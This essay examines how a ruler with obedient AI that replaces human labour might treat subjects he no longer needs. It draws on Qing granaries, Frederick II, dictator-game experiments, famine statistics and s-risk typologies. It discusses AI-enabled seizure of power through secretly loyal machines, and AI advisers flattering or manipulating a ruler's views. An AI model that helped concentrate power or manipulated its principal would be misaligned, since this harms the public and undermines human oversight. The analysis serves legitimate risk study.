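Suppose a country needs 20,000 police officers if most people think the government is legitimate, and 100,000 if they don't. Public approval then saves the ruler the cost of 80,000 officers, and he would be willing to spend up to that much on schools and clinics to get it. If machines could do the same work for a hundredth of the price, approval would save him only what 800 officers cost before. He would also no longer have to convince officers that he deserves to rule, because the machines replacing them would not need convincing.

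A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' work or taxes may still want to believe that he has a right to rule. Max Weber observed that fortunate people are seldom content with their good fortune and want to feel that they have a right to it. A ruler can satisfy that wish by treating his subjects well, but also by deciding that they deserve no better than they get. Many American slaveholders claimed a kind of paternalism, in which a ruler accepts a duty to provide for people who have no say in how he rules them. They described themselves as fathers to people who they said could not look after themselves, but that did not stop them from selling children away from their parents.

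### The granaries of Qing China

Chinese rulers were supposed to store grain against famine. In the fourth century BC the philosopher Mencius told a king that letting people starve beside full granaries and blaming the harvest was like stabbing a man and blaming the weapon. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, did more to fulfil this duty than perhaps any government before it.

*Nourish the People* (Will and Wong, 1991) describes how county officials bought grain for the granaries after the harvest, when it was cheap. In spring, when food ran short, they lent it out or sold it below the market price. The sales were meant to pay for the next purchases but seldom brought in enough, so the state kept adding grain and silver. Between 1740 and 1795 the granaries' reported holdings averaged about 36 million *shi* (a *shi* is roughly 100 litres). That would have fed the whole country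 for only a week or two, but famine rarely struck every province at once.

In 1738 a governor-general called Nasutu set out who should receive grain. After an excellent harvest, only the registered poor would get any, up to 0.2 *shi* per household (about a week's food for a family of four). In an ordinary year, townspeople could also buy it cheaply. In a very bad year, officials would open temporary centres around the county and supply villagers too.

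In 1743, drought ruined the harvest in part of Zhili, the province around Beijing. Officials went from house to house, sorted families by need, and handed out monthly rations of grain and money. The historian Mike Davis, drawing on Will's research, writes that the officials kept about 2 million people alive for eight months. Most of the grain came from outside the affected counties.

The emperors had selfish reasons to pay for all this. Peasants paid most of the taxes, and hungry peasants had brought down earlier dynasties. Will and Wong call grain storage a matter of "political self-interest, not a selfless act of charity", and quote an ancient warning that people in hardship will not carry out a ruler's orders. Subjects could also apply pressure. Swarthmore College's *Chinese elites and commoners use city gods and direct action* describes a campaign to hasten relief after floods in 1742.

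But self-interest doesn't explain everything. In a good year the registered poor paid little tax and were unlikely to rebel, yet Nasutu wanted to feed them. In the old texts, feeding people was both prudent and right, and an emperor who had studied those texts since childhood may not have separated the two.

Officials had mixed motives too. Will and Wong think some sincerely believed in the granaries, while others probably worked hard mainly because their superiors pressed them and might punish them for neglect. The Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735, checked on the granaries himself and berated officials who neglected them. Late in the century, a favourite named Heshen came to dominate the government. Will and Wong suspect that promotion then depended more on belonging to the right faction, and that officials therefore took the granaries less seriously. If so, conviction alone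 was not enough to keep the system working well.

Generosity could also serve the emperor's vanity. In 1745 Yongzheng's son, the Qianlong emperor, announced that every province would pay no land tax for a year, to celebrate his tenth year on the throne. The treasury was unusually low and expensive border wars were starting. He later made similar gifts to mark his own birthdays and his mother's. Landowners paid the tax, so they probably gained more than the labourers and tenants who were most likely to go hungry.

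The granaries declined slowly. In the late 1760s the army took between a third and a half of the stocks in the south-west for a war in Burma. Thirty years later the community granaries of Yunnan province still held only half of what they should have, and the governor-general blamed the shortage on that war. Hubei's granaries were more than 1 million *shi* short after a rebellion that ended in 1804, and nearly 1.3 million short forty years later. Some officials also argued that the state should store silver and let merchants bring in the food.

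Will and Wong warn against treating this as a simple collapse. In 1787 the government still shipped several hundred thousand *shi* to Fujian and Taiwan from provinces far inland, and between the mid-1820s and 1838 Henan replaced nearly all of a 1.1 million *shi* shortfall. But stocks changed much less from year to year after 1812 than before 1795, which suggests that officials were handing out and replacing less grain.

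Around 9 to 13 million people died in the famine that followed the drought of 1876 in northern China. The state was unprepared, and *North China famine, 1876-79* lists the end of the granary system among the reasons, along with rebellions, foreign attacks, a shortage of money and weak leadership.

Although the emperors needed their peasants' taxes throughout this decline and never renounced the duty to feed them, the granaries did not stay full once wars took the grain and supervision slackened. A ruler with plenty of AI would find both problems easier, because he could afford the grain and, if he really controlled his machines, could rely on them to manage it as ordered. But someone would still have to keep telling the machines to feed people, as Yongzheng kept telling his officials.

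The duty itself might also weaken. Rulers learned it from tutors, priests and ministers who reproached them, and it may have lasted partly because states that fed their people were stronger. An independent ruler's descendants might hear of it only as an old custom. But customs can last for centuries after they stop being useful, so this decline could be very slow.

### Frederick II and torture

Frederick II became king of Prussia on 31 May 1740. After a hard winter, one of his first acts was to sell grain from the state's stores cheaply to the poor. Within days he also told his courts to stop torturing suspects, except in cases of treason and of murders with many victims or culprits. By the mid-1750s he had ended those exceptions too.

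He was under little pressure to do this. No parliament could demand it, and ordinary Prussians were not protesting on behalf of suspected thieves. He did not publish the order, apparently because he thought criminals would take advantage of it, so he can hardly have meant it to win over his subjects. He later wrote that it was better to let twenty guilty people go than to sacrifice one innocent person. He wanted philosophers such as Voltaire to admire him, but he seems to have believed what he wrote.

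Frederick also gave up very little with this reform. The legal historian John Langbein argues that European courts no longer relied on torture because they had already found ways to convict people without a confession. Frederick at first kept torture for the crimes he thought most dangerous to the state. His scruples were also narrow. That December he invaded the Austrian province of Silesia, starting a war that killed a great many people, and his army went on beating soldiers savagely for small offences.

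So a ruler's conscience can protect people who have no hold over him, at least when protecting them requires little sacrifice and doesn't make him feel less safe. His successors determine whether the protection lasts. The Gestapo tortured prisoners in Frederick's capital less than two centuries after his reform.

### What experiments on power and generosity found

Psychologists and economists have studied how people behave when they can take whatever they like. In the simplest experiment, called the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say.

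In a 2011 meta-analysis, the legal scholar Christoph Engel combined the results of more than 600 versions of the game. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money. Around 36% of them gave nothing, 17% shared it equally and 5% gave all of it away. People gave more when the recipient seemed to deserve it.

How much people give depends on what the rules allow. In a 2007 experiment by John List, 71% of players gave something in the usual version of the dictator game. When he also let players take up to $5 from the other person, only 10% gave anything. A real ruler can always take, so the usual version probably makes people look too generous.

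Lowering the cost of giving makes some people more generous, but not everyone. James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 2002 on a version of the dictator game in which each unit given away could be worth up to three times as much to the recipient as to the giver. Many people changed how much they gave as this rate changed, but just under a quarter kept everything at every rate.

In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and three colleagues published experiments in which some players were leaders who decided how much money they and their followers would get. Leaders could take extra, but the group as a whole then lost money. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took more when they had more followers or more freedom over how to divide the money. In the second, with 240, people who had scored well on an honesty test behaved better at first, but their honesty did not stop power from corrupting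 them.

These results seem to support the saying that power corrupts. But the leaders could enrich themselves only at their followers' expense, and a ruler with an automated economy wouldn't need to do that. Research published by Jon Maner and Nicole Mead in 2010 suggests that insecurity is partly why leaders mistreat their followers. They found that leaders who enjoyed dominating others would harm their own group to protect an insecure position, for instance by withholding useful information, but not when their position was secure.

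These experiments are weak evidence of how somebody would run a country. The players usually had a few dollars to divide, and a stranger who got nothing went home no worse off. A session lasted perhaps an hour, and then the leader became an ordinary student again. Unlike some rulers, the leaders had not spent decades surrounded by people who were afraid to disagree with them, or come to see the other players as enemies of the nation.

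The small stakes are realistic in one way. The cost of feeding a country might matter as little to an extremely rich ruler as a few dollars do to a student. But his subjects' lives would depend on his choice. That might make him more generous than the students, though it might not if he never met his subjects.

### Herd and cousin_it on a ruler with obedient AI

In 2026 Seth Herd, who has studied how people reason towards conclusions they like, debated this with a writer who goes by cousin_it. They exchanged drafts for about a month, each revising his statement to meet the other's objections. Both would prefer that nobody built AI far more capable than people, or that such AI followed human morality instead of one person's orders. They disagreed about what to do if neither happened and obedient AI of this kind could belong to either very few people or a great many.

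Herd thinks one person in control would probably be less dangerous than many. If many people had AI that could invent new weapons, he argues, the most vicious of them might use it first. He also thinks a single ruler would probably turn out quite well, for three reasons.

First, a ruler could make all his subjects richer than kings by telling his AI to do it, and the expense would be too small for him to notice. Herd thinks most people wish others at least a little more good than harm, and that this would be enough to make a ruler generous.

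He also argues that greed and ignorance caused most of the suffering under past rulers. Leopold II wanted rubber, and American settlers wanted land. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that the region could not keep producing. A ruler with plentiful wealth and an honest, expert AI adviser would have no reason to make such mistakes.

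Herd's most unusual claim is that secure power improves people. Past rulers knew that losing power could mean torture and death for themselves and their families, and he thinks this fear made them worse. A ruler who could never lose power would have no such fear, and could spend centuries listening to criticism and discussing it with his AI. Herd accepts that a true sadist would not improve. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1–10%, but he says he is very uncertain, and the figure is his own judgement rather than an estimate from data.

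In reply, cousin_it argues that, historically, subjects have usually fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. The same man, Leopold II, governed Belgians decently and the Congolese horribly. A ruler who didn't need people's labour might treat them as the early United States treated Native Americans. Even a kind ruler might force his religion or ideology on everyone, or discard us and create new creatures to care for.

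cousin_it does not expect a ruler to accept an honest adviser either. He argues that rulers have always wanted people who agree with them, and would want the same from AI. Flattery might lead a ruler to see other people as less and less real. If there were several such rulers, competition would favour those who spent least on ordinary people.

Another objection, from a reader of the debate, was that comfort makes people complacent, because they often improve morally only when hardship or unhappiness forces them to. A ruler with endless entertainment might never ask his AI how to become a better person. The reader compared him to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and would be unlikely to grow up well. Herd answered that the ruler wouldn't have to improve. If he cared about people slightly more than he wanted them to suffer, he could ask his AI to make their lives better.

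That reader also pointed out that the AI might shape the ruler's views. It could encourage him to find and correct contradictions in his beliefs, as Herd hopes, but it could just as easily persuade him that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist. The outcome might then depend as much on the company that trained the AI as on the ruler's character.

Herd concedes much of another objection, that the struggle for power selects for bad people. He thinks malevolent people make up less than 1% of humanity but a larger share of the powerful. He replies that people also rise by seeming trustworthy and cooperative. That is true, but someone who seizes a state with an army of machines secretly loyal to him needs far fewer people to trust him than a politician does.

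Each of them overstates what history shows. Power alone can't explain why Leopold treated Belgians and Congolese so differently, since he profited from the Congolese in a way he couldn't from Belgians. Gulf rulers also provide well for citizens who can't vote them out. But greed and ignorance explain less than Herd suggests. They explain the Congo well, but the Great Leap Forward only in part, because Mao dismissed the minister who told him what was going wrong, and they hardly explain why the Khmer Rouge killed doctors. Leopold was also already very rich when he acquired the Congo, and his wealth hadn't made him less greedy.

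The claim that security improves people has some support from Maner and Mead's experiments, and from Young's findings on leaders who felt safe in office. But no one has studied a person who could never lose power. Security might remove both a ruler's fear and his reasons to control himself, and we don't know which would matter more over a lifetime, let alone over centuries.

### Whether cheap generosity would be enough

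The argument about cost holds even if power doesn't make anyone a better person, as long as the ruler cares about his subjects a little and is so rich that even slight concern is enough for him to provide for them.

Rich countries' foreign aid gives some idea of how generous people are to strangers whose votes and work they don't need. In 2024 these countries gave about 0.33% of their national income. World output was about $110 trillion. If AI multiplied that by 100 and whoever controlled the output gave away the same share, every person on Earth would receive about $4,400 a year. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. If we ignore price differences between countries, output would have to grow about 25-fold for the same share to bring everyone up to that line. If it grew only tenfold, each person would get about $440 a year.

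So the argument can hold even if the ruler isn't exceptionally good, but it requires enormous growth, food and shelter that stay cheap, and no rival whose weapons spending the ruler feels he has to match.

Even when help is cheap, a ruler may not provide it. President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea could have had every child vaccinated for a tiny share of his oil money, but he let many of them die. Herd could reply that Obiang was insecure, surrounded by allies who expected money, and short of competent officials. Such a ruler might have had the children vaccinated if he only had to tell a machine to do it, but Obiang had decades to hire foreigners for the job.

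More than a third of people gave nothing to strangers in the dictator game, although Herd states that hardly anyone does this. Many of them would surely help a starving child, so the game overstates the danger, but a ruler with no regard for his subjects will not feed them, however little it costs. Some rulers have had almost no regard for particular groups, as the Nazis did for the patients they killed in the T4 programme.

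AI would also make cruelty easier. It would let a ruler do more of whatever he already wants, which would help the people he likes and endanger those he hates.

A rich ruler could give everyone a large house without giving up anything he valued. But he would have to give up some control to let people insult him, leave the country or raise their children in a faith he despised, even if this cost him no money. Frederick stopped torturing thieves years before he stopped torturing suspected traitors. We might therefore expect a rich and mildly kind ruler to keep people well fed long before he let them be free.

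Finally, the ruler and all his successors would have to remain willing to provide. He would have little reason to stop a payment that cost him almost nothing, but the people receiving it would be powerless if he did. They would be safer if they owned land and machines, because they would not depend on his kindness alone for food. He could confiscate those too, but he would have to decide to harm them, and a merely indifferent ruler might not bother.

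## Indifference or cruelty as the main cause of suffering

A ruler who neither needs his subjects nor cares about them could leave them alone, let them starve or take their land without hating them. A ruler who hates them could do far worse to each of them. Indifference would probably kill more people than cruelty, because it is likely to be much more common. Whether it would also cause more suffering depends largely on how many people under indifferent rulers could still provide for themselves.

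### Famine and deliberate killing in the twentieth century

History allows a rough comparison between famine deaths and deliberate killings by governments. In *Famine in the Twentieth Century* (2000), Devereux counted more than 70 million famine deaths. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people, and its figures for those that began between 1900 and 1999 add up to about 106 million deaths. Devereux's total is lower partly because he left out some episodes in which governments or armies starved people on purpose, as Our World in Data points out.

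Estimates of deliberate killing vary even more. A *Foreign Affairs* review of Valentino's book gives a range of 60 million to 150 million for the century. On his website, *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist Rudolph Rummel puts murders by governments at 262 million, up from his earlier total of 174 million. He added 38 million deaths from Mao's famine, none of which he had counted as murder until he came to believe that Mao had known about the starvation and carried on. He added another 50 million for colonial rule.

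The totals for famine and for killing also overlap. The Soviet prisoners of war whom Germany starved appear both in the World Peace Foundation's table and in most counts of Nazi victims. *The end of famine?* (de Waal, 2017) cites an estimate that 1.21 million of the Khmer Rouge's 1.75 million victims in Cambodia starved.

We assume, for illustration, that governments killed 60 million people by means other than starvation. The next table shows how the totals change as we move the most disputed famines from one column to the other.

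| Famines counted as deliberate killing | Famine deaths (millions) | Deliberate killings (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 60 |
| German starvation policies, 1939–45 | 96 | 70 |
| Also the Soviet famines of 1931–33 | 90 | 76 |
| Also China, 1958–62 | 54 | 112 |

China's famine alone decides which column is larger. If the 60 million were 120 million instead, killing would exceed famine in every row.

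The number of deaths in China is uncertain. The table uses the World Peace Foundation's figure of 36 million, but the foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts it at about 30 million, and a Tufts Now (2018) interview with de Waal gives "more than 18 million". The foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) states as a rule of thumb that data are worse for more severe emergencies.

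Famine deaths are also a poor measure of indifference. In *The purposes of starvation*, Conley and de Waal (2019) object that people wrongly treat mass starvation as a natural disaster or an unfortunate side effect of war. In the World Peace Foundation's *Who is the World’s Greatest Famine Criminal?*, de Waal attributes 53 million deaths, almost 40% of all famine deaths since 1870, to famines that five rulers (Mao, Hitler, Stalin, Leopold II and Pol Pot) deliberately created. He accepts that Mao did not set out to kill people on a large scale. Mao's famine came from using peasants without regard for them, and a ruler whose machines grew the food would have no motive to use peasants that way.

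Neglect by itself killed fewer people in these famines than the totals suggest. Famines that the World Peace Foundation attributes to drought or floods and failed relief, without war or seizures of food, account for only a few million of the century's deaths. The figure would be much higher if the count began earlier, because the famines of 1876–78 and 1896–97 in British India together killed 11.6 million people. De Waal quotes a British writer of the time, who said the public had regarded Bengal as a vast warehouse and its people as "an accidental circumstance". But Bengal was valuable to Britain as a warehouse, so these deaths too came partly from Britain's use of India.

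Most neglect never causes a famine, but it can still kill many people. About 5 million children under five die every year, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhoea, malaria or complications at birth that cheap care could have prevented. At that rate, 100 million die in twenty years. Not all of these deaths are due to neglect, since some governments are too poor to prevent them, although richer countries could pay. If even half are, neglect has killed more people in the past few decades than any tyrant.

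Neglect has also become less deadly as the world has grown richer. The World Peace Foundation estimates that famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, but fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. De Waal thinks better public health was probably the main reason, since most famine victims used to die of infections. Vaccination programs and clean water systems continue to protect people even when a ruler does nothing new, as long as someone maintains them.

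### What a count of deaths leaves out

Death counts leave out suffering that doesn't kill, and they don't distinguish quick deaths from slow ones. They exclude a prisoner whom a secret policeman tortures for a year and then releases, and a slave who is whipped to make him work for forty years and dies of old age. Someone killed instantly in his sleep counts the same as someone who starves to death, which takes a healthy adult about two months.

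In his 2017 talk *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*, Max Daniel distinguishes how many individuals an event affects from how bad it is for each of them. A rough measure of suffering would multiply the number of victims by the intensity and duration of their suffering. We can estimate the number and sometimes the duration, but there is no agreed way to compare the intensity of, say, torture and hunger.

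Even that measure misses some harm to groups. The World Peace Foundation notes that people usually judge a famine by its excess deaths, but starvation can also destroy the society itself. Dannenbaum, in *Siege Starvation*, calls the starving of a besieged population "societal torture". A mother who hides bread from her neighbour's children may survive the siege, but she and the neighbour may never trust each other again.

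Counting deaths therefore tends to understate the harm of cruelty and forced labour compared with neglect. But measuring only suffering would understate the harm of killing, because it leaves out the years of life lost.

### Working horses after the tractor

Horses are the best-known example of a population that stopped being needed. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had when tractors arrived. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

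When American farmers bought tractors, they stopped breeding replacement horses, kept an old favourite or two, and sold many of the rest to slaughterhouses, some of which supplied pet-food factories. They did this because horses were expensive to keep, not because they had turned against them. Feeding horses took roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, and a farmer who got rid of his team could sell the oats it would have eaten.

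Many of the remaining horses had better lives. In nineteenth-century cities, drivers whipped horses through traffic, and a horse that pulled streetcars typically wore out in about five years. Such treatment was one reason Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1866. Tractors and cars ended most of this treatment. By 2017 the United States had about 7 million horses again, mostly because people enjoyed riding and racing them.

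When people no longer needed horses, the result was therefore fewer horses, a good deal of killing and less cruelty. The harm fell on the horses that were already alive when their owners stopped wanting them. The smaller population was not in itself a form of suffering, because a foal that is never bred cannot suffer.

The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways. Farmers decided how many foals were born, but people decide for themselves whether to have children, so a ruler who wanted to shrink the population quickly would have to use force. Unlike horses, people can own property and work for one another. Even if no ruler or company wants to employ them, they can grow food, nurse their parents and teach each other's children. They can also vote or rebel, which makes them safer in a democracy but may make them look dangerous to an autocrat. Almost nobody thought that killing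 a healthy horse needed much justification, whereas most people think that killing a person does.

### Farmed animals

People need farmed animals, and most of these animals fare much worse than horses do now. The world's farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. A chicken raised for meat usually lives about six weeks in a shed with thousands of others. Breeders have made these birds grow so fast that many have trouble carrying their own weight. In a 2008 study of 51,000 birds in British flocks, Toby Knowles and colleagues found that, at about 40 days old, over 27% walked poorly and 3% could hardly walk. Many pregnant sows spend months in crates too narrow to turn round in.

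Farm workers who beat animals for fun cause only a small part of the animals' suffering. An essay summarised in Faunalytics' *Varieties Of Harm To Animals In Industrial Farming* distinguishes harm by abusive individuals from harm built into the system. Most of the suffering would remain even if every farmer were kind but had to compete on price.

Suppose that giving chickens more space would save 2 in every 100 but raise the cost of each bird by 10%. A farmer who considered only his profits would let the two die. He doesn't need any particular bird, and he needs the flock only to put on weight, whether or not the birds are well. The rubber companies in the Congo treated people in much the same way. Farmers' need for chickens also increases the number that suffer, because they breed billions that would not otherwise exist.

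Animals fare worse when people need them and are indifferent to them than when people are merely indifferent. City pigeons, for instance, get no help and often die young, but nobody keeps them in crates. If the same is true of rulers and their subjects, a ruler who doesn't need his subjects could spare them the kind of treatment that has caused the most suffering among animals.

However, people have mostly been useful for what they can do, while chickens are useful for their flesh. Machines could replace the effort of horses and workers, but they did not replace the chicken. Automatic feeders and ventilation let one worker look after tens of thousands of birds, so farmers depended less on workers while the number of animals grew. If a ruler with advanced AI needed none of his subjects' work but still wanted to use their bodies, for example for sex or medical experiments, he might treat them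 as farmers treat chickens.

Chickens also cannot complain, and most people think they matter much less than humans. Farming is therefore a poor guide to how most rulers would treat people they saw as fellow humans. It is a better guide to how rulers might treat groups they saw as less than fully human, which is how many rulers have seen slaves or conquered peoples.

### Side effects and intended suffering

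A small group of researchers studies suffering risks, or s-risks. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni follows Althaus and Gloor in defining these as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The researchers usually have in mind far more victims than any country has people, including animals and perhaps AI systems, but their distinctions also apply to a single ruler and his subjects.

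Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) divides s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, into three kinds. Incidental risks arise when suffering is a side effect of someone pursuing another aim. In agential risks, someone causes suffering deliberately, as a sadistic ruler would. Natural risks come from processes such as disease and hunger among wild animals. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor mostly discuss side effects. They worry, for example, that a very powerful AI might find programs capable of suffering useful for its goals and run them without any wish to hurt them.

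In Baumann's typology, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, people who cause incidental suffering either do not care about it or would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent it. By this standard, the suffering caused by the Congo's rubber quotas and by most famines due to neglect was incidental, even though some of the men who enforced the quotas were cruel. The suffering in the Holocaust was agential, meaning that the perpetrators intended to cause it.

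The boundary between agential and incidental risks is less clear than their names suggest. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, lists hatred or indifference towards other groups among the causes of agential risks, while Baumann puts indifference under incidental ones. This matters for classifying reckless famines, where the ruler doesn't want the suffering but has chosen it.

Intended suffering is still worth treating separately. An indifferent ruler, who causes suffering as a side effect, has no reason to cause more than his aim requires, and he will stop if he finds an easier way to achieve it. A sadistic ruler wants the suffering itself, so he has a reason to keep his victims alive and conscious. Better technology would therefore tend to reduce the harm an indifferent ruler does and increase the harm a sadistic one does.

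### One cruel ruler among ninety-nine indifferent ones

An example with invented numbers shows how one cruel ruler could cause more suffering than many indifferent ones. Suppose 100 rulers have 10 million subjects each and no longer need them. Ninety-nine of the rulers are indifferent and one is cruel. Let one unit of suffering be a year of severe hunger for one person.

| | Each indifferent ruler | The cruel ruler |
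|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects who suffer in a year | 5% | 20% |
| Units of suffering per victim | 1 | 50 |
| Total units in a year | 500,000 | 100 million |

The ninety-nine indifferent rulers together cause 49.5 million units of suffering a year, about half as much as the cruel one. Someone living under a ruler chosen at random from the hundred would have a 99% chance of an indifferent one, but her expected suffering would be 495,000 units a year from indifference and 1 million from cruelty.

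The result depends most on the assumption that indifferent rulers would leave 5% of their subjects without a living. If they left more than about 10% without one, indifference would cause more suffering than cruelty. If they took their subjects' land and half of the subjects went hungry, indifference would cause 495 million units of suffering, about five times as much as cruelty.

Changing the other assumptions could also reverse the result. Indifference would be worse if fewer than about one ruler in 200 was cruel, or if a year under the cruel ruler was less than about 25 times as bad as a year of hunger. We have little evidence on how common malevolent rulers are and no accepted way to measure how much worse torture is than hunger. Laws on property and welfare, however, can change the share of people who go hungry.

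The example also shows that counting only suffering understates the harm of mass death. If the indifferent rulers let all 990 million of their subjects starve to death within two months, the total would be only 165 million units, at one unit per person per year. The cruel ruler would exceed that in under two years, but few people would conclude that the cruel ruler's outcome was worse.

### Whether people could provide for themselves

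Under an exactly indifferent ruler, who would neither harm his subjects nor feed them, everything would depend on what they had of their own.

Farmers might live much as they did before. A town with solar panels, workshop machines and its own AI could live much better than that, even if the ruler's factories made everything more cheaply and the townspeople had nothing to sell him.

More than half of the world's people, however, live in towns and cities, and most of them own no farmland and live on wages or pensions. De Waal repeats the historian Richard Tawney's comparison of a poor peasant to a man standing up to his neck in water, whom even a ripple might drown. An office worker in a rich country is much safer than that now, but if she lost both her job and her state payments, she would be worse off than a peasant with a field.

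Hunger of this kind might be hard to see. De Waal expects future famines to strike small pockets of people, perhaps single households, instead of whole regions, as local inequality grows. A former accountant could run out of food while neighbours who owned shares in AI companies ate well. A ruler would find such victims easier to overlook, but they would also live near people who could help them.

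People can provide for themselves only if the ruler leaves their property alone. Farmers stopped growing oats for horses because they could use the land for something else, and a ruler might decide the same about land that grows wheat for people. De Waal writes that on colonial frontiers in America and Australasia, settlers who drove out native peoples often used famine to do it.

How much land an automated economy would need depends on how fast it grew. The world now uses energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts. Solar farms in sunny places yield perhaps 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying all the world's energy this way would take about 2 million square kilometres, an eighth of the area of the world's cropland, and there is plenty of desert for that. Ten times as much energy would take 20 million square kilometres, more than all the world's cropland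 and over twice the area of the Sahara.

A ruler's indifference would protect his subjects only as long as he had no use for what they owned. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take 78 years to increase tenfold, but only 9 if AI and robots raised growth to 30%. A ruler might therefore ignore a farming village for years and then clear it when he needed the land for solar farms. Nuclear power or solar panels in space could avoid this, and he might want far less than ten times as much energy.

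Owning an AI might help subjects more than owning land, because the AI could design tools, diagnose illnesses and find buyers for their goods. But it could also help them make weapons or organise a revolt, so a ruler who would never bother to confiscate a plough might ban private AI. He would then see people who kept it in secret as enemies. The safest possessions under an indifferent ruler would be useful to their owners but neither valuable nor dangerous to him.

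### How long it would last

Most past tyrannies were limited by the ruler's lifespan or his dependence on the army. Stalin died in March 1953, and later that month his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was overthrown and executed in December 1989, within days of the army changing sides.

A regime usually survives its ruler's death. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. The Soviet Union remained a dictatorship after Stalin died, but it killed far fewer people. In North Korea, by contrast, the prison camps remained after power passed from father to son twice.

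Suppose that each year a cruel regime has a 2% chance of passing to a milder successor, a 2% chance of falling to a revolt or coup, and a 1% chance of losing a war. With these invented numbers, it would have a 5% chance of ending each year and would last 20 years on average. If machines made revolts and coups impossible, the average would rise to 33 years. If the ruler could also make sure that his successors were no milder than he was, it would rise to 100 years.

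AI might make that last step possible. A dictator has never been able to control what his heirs do once he is dead, because the soldiers and officials then obey someone else. Machines might go on enforcing his instructions until someone managed to change them, and an ambitious heir would try hard to do so, since machines that still followed a dead man's orders would be of little use to him. Medicine developed with AI might also let rulers live longer.

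If rulers stayed in power longer, both indifference and cruelty would cause more suffering, but cruelty would probably add more. After some years, the people an indifferent ruler neglected would have died, left or found another way to live. A sadistic ruler would want new victims when the old ones died, and could keep finding them for as long as he ruled.

Indifference could also eventually turn into cruelty. Rulers who did not need their subjects might leave them alone for a century, but the subjects would have no more power than before, and the next ruler might hate them.
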